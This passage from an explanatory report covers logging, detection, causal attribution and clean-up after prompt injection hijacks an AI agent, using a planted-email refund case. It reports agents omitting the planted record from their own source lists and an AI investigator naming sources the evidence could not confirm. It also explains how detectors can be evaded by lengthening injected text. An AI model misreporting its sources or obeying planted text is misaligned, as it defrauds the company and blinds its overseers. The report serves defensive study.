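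The sources field is the hardest to get right. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined saved runs of a simulated banking agent that had to name the inputs behind each action with short labels such as "in-3". Two language models acting as investigators received the logs. In 28 cases, the investigator needed a missing table that linked labels to records. Anthropic's Sonnet model still named a source in 26 of them. Twenty-two of these guesses were correct, but the evidence it had could not confirm them. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

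An agent's own list of sources can also be wrong. In separate runs by Yun and colleagues, planted text caused four unauthorised actions, and each time the agent left the planted record off its list for the first such action. The surrounding software should therefore record what was in the prompt instead of relying on the agent's list.

Logs also need protection from the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs. Software can also sign each entry and link it to the previous one with a hash, so that a later change breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues cite a system called Aegis that checks each tool call and keeps signed, hash-linked records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, far less than a model takes to respond, but it only partly recorded who had delegated what.

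A signed log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and proposes testing the log's coverage against a record that the agent does not write. This is easy with refunds, where if the payment service lists 41 for the day and the agent's log lists 40, the log is missing one. But when an agent reads a web page, there may be no second record to compare.

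The sources field also takes the most storage. A long prompt goes back to the model with every step, so a log that records each prompt in full stores the same documents many times. The company can store each document once and refer to it by its hash, but it also has to keep a copy of each web page, because the page may change and its text can't be recovered from the hash. Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full records only for risky actions and summaries for the rest. This saves space, but the full record may be missing for a session that looked harmless and saved a note that caused trouble a month later.

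The log also becomes a second copy of customers' emails and personal records, which makes it attractive to attackers. If an agent reads a configuration file full of passwords, as in the NordLayer case, a complete log contains those passwords. The software should remove secrets before it writes an entry, and identify a token by a reference number instead of storing the token. The company also has to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the entries.

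Legal requirements are less specific than this list. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic event logging once it applies, but Surapani and colleagues note that the Act requires traceability without prescribing a particular design. A refund assistant may not even count as high-risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls for developers to record how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, which nobody can yet do reliably.

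### Detecting misuse from behaviour

David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the planted text right. If ScopeGate refuses a payout to an unknown account five times in an hour, someone should read the emails that came in during that hour. This check takes little effort, and its alerts are easy to understand. But he offers it as a possibility, not a measured result. An attacker who has practised elsewhere may succeed at the first attempt, and the $180 refund caused no failed calls.

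Security teams also look for departures from normal behaviour. This works well for a fixed program, which makes the same calls with the same input every time. Agents are less regular. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same results. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the values in the calls scored 0.69. For vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the values scored only 0.52.

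The models tested were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may behave more consistently. Still, the result is discouraging in the support assistant's case, because "Deal with the message from customer 4417" is a vague request and a harmful refund may differ from a proper one only in its values. The only visible oddity in the $180 refund is the missing delivery check, which an agent might also skip without an attack. Yagubyan found that 60% of the differences between runs began within the first two calls, and suggests monitoring those calls. That would save effort but miss this refund, which was the third call.

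*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports a related difficulty in finding unregistered agents on employees' computers. In one test, an agent and an ordinary script ran the same commands with the same pattern of connections, so rules based only on behaviour either flagged both or missed both. The paper concludes that the useful question is whether the tool is authorised, which cannot be determined from its behaviour.

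Detectors that score whole sessions look better in published tests than they would in use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors with rarer attacks. One of them, given a hijacked session and a harmless one at random, scored the hijacked one higher 87.9% of the time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked:

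- The detector flags 77.1% of the 20 hijacked sessions, or about 15.
- It also flags 19.2% of the 980 harmless ones, or about 188.

If 2% of sessions were hijacked, an analyst would have to open about 203 sessions to find 15 attacks, with about 12 false alerts for every real one. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, one alert in 250 would be real. The test included many deliberately difficult harmless sessions, but even without them, fewer than 12% of alerts would be real at the 2% rate.

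The same detector did worse with unfamiliar tools, flagging 65.7% of harmless sessions when Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names it had learned. An attacker could also evade it by lengthening the planted text. Adding 1,200 characters cut the share of attacks it caught from 77.1% to 3.3%, although nobody tested whether the longer text would still mislead an agent. Another detector, which read the full text of each session, was almost perfect on the first collection of attacks but no better than chance on a second, because it had learned how the researchers generated the data.

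Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set, performed better on the second collection. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, so about a third of its alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate. On the first collection, that share was about one in twenty. AlignmentCheck would also have trouble with the $180 refund, since a refund is a reasonable response to a complaint.

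These detectors examine finished sessions, so even a correct alert comes after the money has gone. They are more useful for choosing which sessions to review than for stopping an attack.

### Tracing an action to the text that caused it

Once someone has reported the refund, investigators can test what caused it by removing one piece of the prompt at a time. *CausalArmor* (2026) measures the influence of a piece X on a call as

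influence of X = log P(call | whole prompt) − log P(call | prompt without X)

P is the probability that the model writes this call. If removing the email makes the refund much less likely, the email has a large influence. In successful attacks on AgentDojo, the harmful call depended heavily on the planted passage and little on the user's request. *AttriGuard* (2026) similarly separates calls that the user's intent supports from those that outside content drives.

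In the support assistant's case, this measure would probably identify the email but not show whether anything was wrong. An honest complaint would also strongly influence the refund, because the employee's request doesn't mention a refund. The investigators would still have to read the email and check the courier's record.

Testing every piece this way requires running a model many times. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that needs no access to the agent's own model. Three small open models rank the earlier steps, and another model decides when they disagree. On 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which policy an action followed or where an account number came from, the method found the right source step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model. These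 figures cover all types of question, of which unsafe behaviour is only one. An investigator could use such a tool to decide what to read first, but not as proof, because more than a third of its answers were wrong.

Cai and colleagues got better results on a narrower problem. Their tool, Origin, analyses an application's source code to find the function call through which malicious content entered. In the GPT-Researcher case, 1,518 candidate calls remained after the analyst had used the log to exclude others. With Origin, an analyst found every entry point in eight incidents across five applications. But Origin works only on applications whose code fixes the order of steps, which excludes the support assistant. Finding the call identifies the poisoned file only if the application logged the call's values. Otherwise, the developers learn where to add logging.

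### What to clean up besides the token

Replacing the assistant's token would do little here, because nobody stole it. The planted text may also have left copies or permissions behind. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, lists memory clean-up, removal of poisoned documents and revocation among the safeguards for agents. Across all types of safeguard, the sources linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack 660 times, but directly tested only 278 of those links.

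For the refund, a thorough response would go roughly like this:

1. *Stop the agent.* *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, advises revoking its credentials, blocking outgoing traffic and freezing queued jobs. Revocation makes sense at this stage even without a theft, because it stops further calls while the cause is unknown.
2. *Preserve the evidence.* The company copies the conversation, the retrieved documents and the agent's memory before anyone deletes the email.
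3. *Find every affected session.* If the log records sources, a search for the email's identifier finds the other sessions that read it, and the notes those sessions saved.
4. *Clean memory and the index.* The company removes the notes and any indexed copies of the email, including a policy document into which someone pasted its text.
5. *Revoke what the agent granted.* This covers consent given to outside applications, webhooks, and tokens for sub-agents. The company may have to find the sub-agents' tokens itself, since the three frameworks that Dantuluri and Sundi examined do not cancel them by default.

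The fourth step is difficult without good records. *memorywire* (2026), a paper on a format for agent memory, tested recovery by planting 30 false entries in a memory store. It scored each method on whether it removed the false entries, kept the useful ones and prevented the false ones from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Detectors that examine content scored 0.036, because they look for typical attack wording and leaked secrets. A note that customer 4417 needs no delivery check contains neither. Records of where each entry came from helped recovery most.

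Restoring an old backup is risky because the planted text may have been in memory for months before anyone noticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends rebuilding memories and search indexes from records of known origin. It also advises keeping backups where ordinary agents cannot reach them, since an attacker may use the agent to destroy them.
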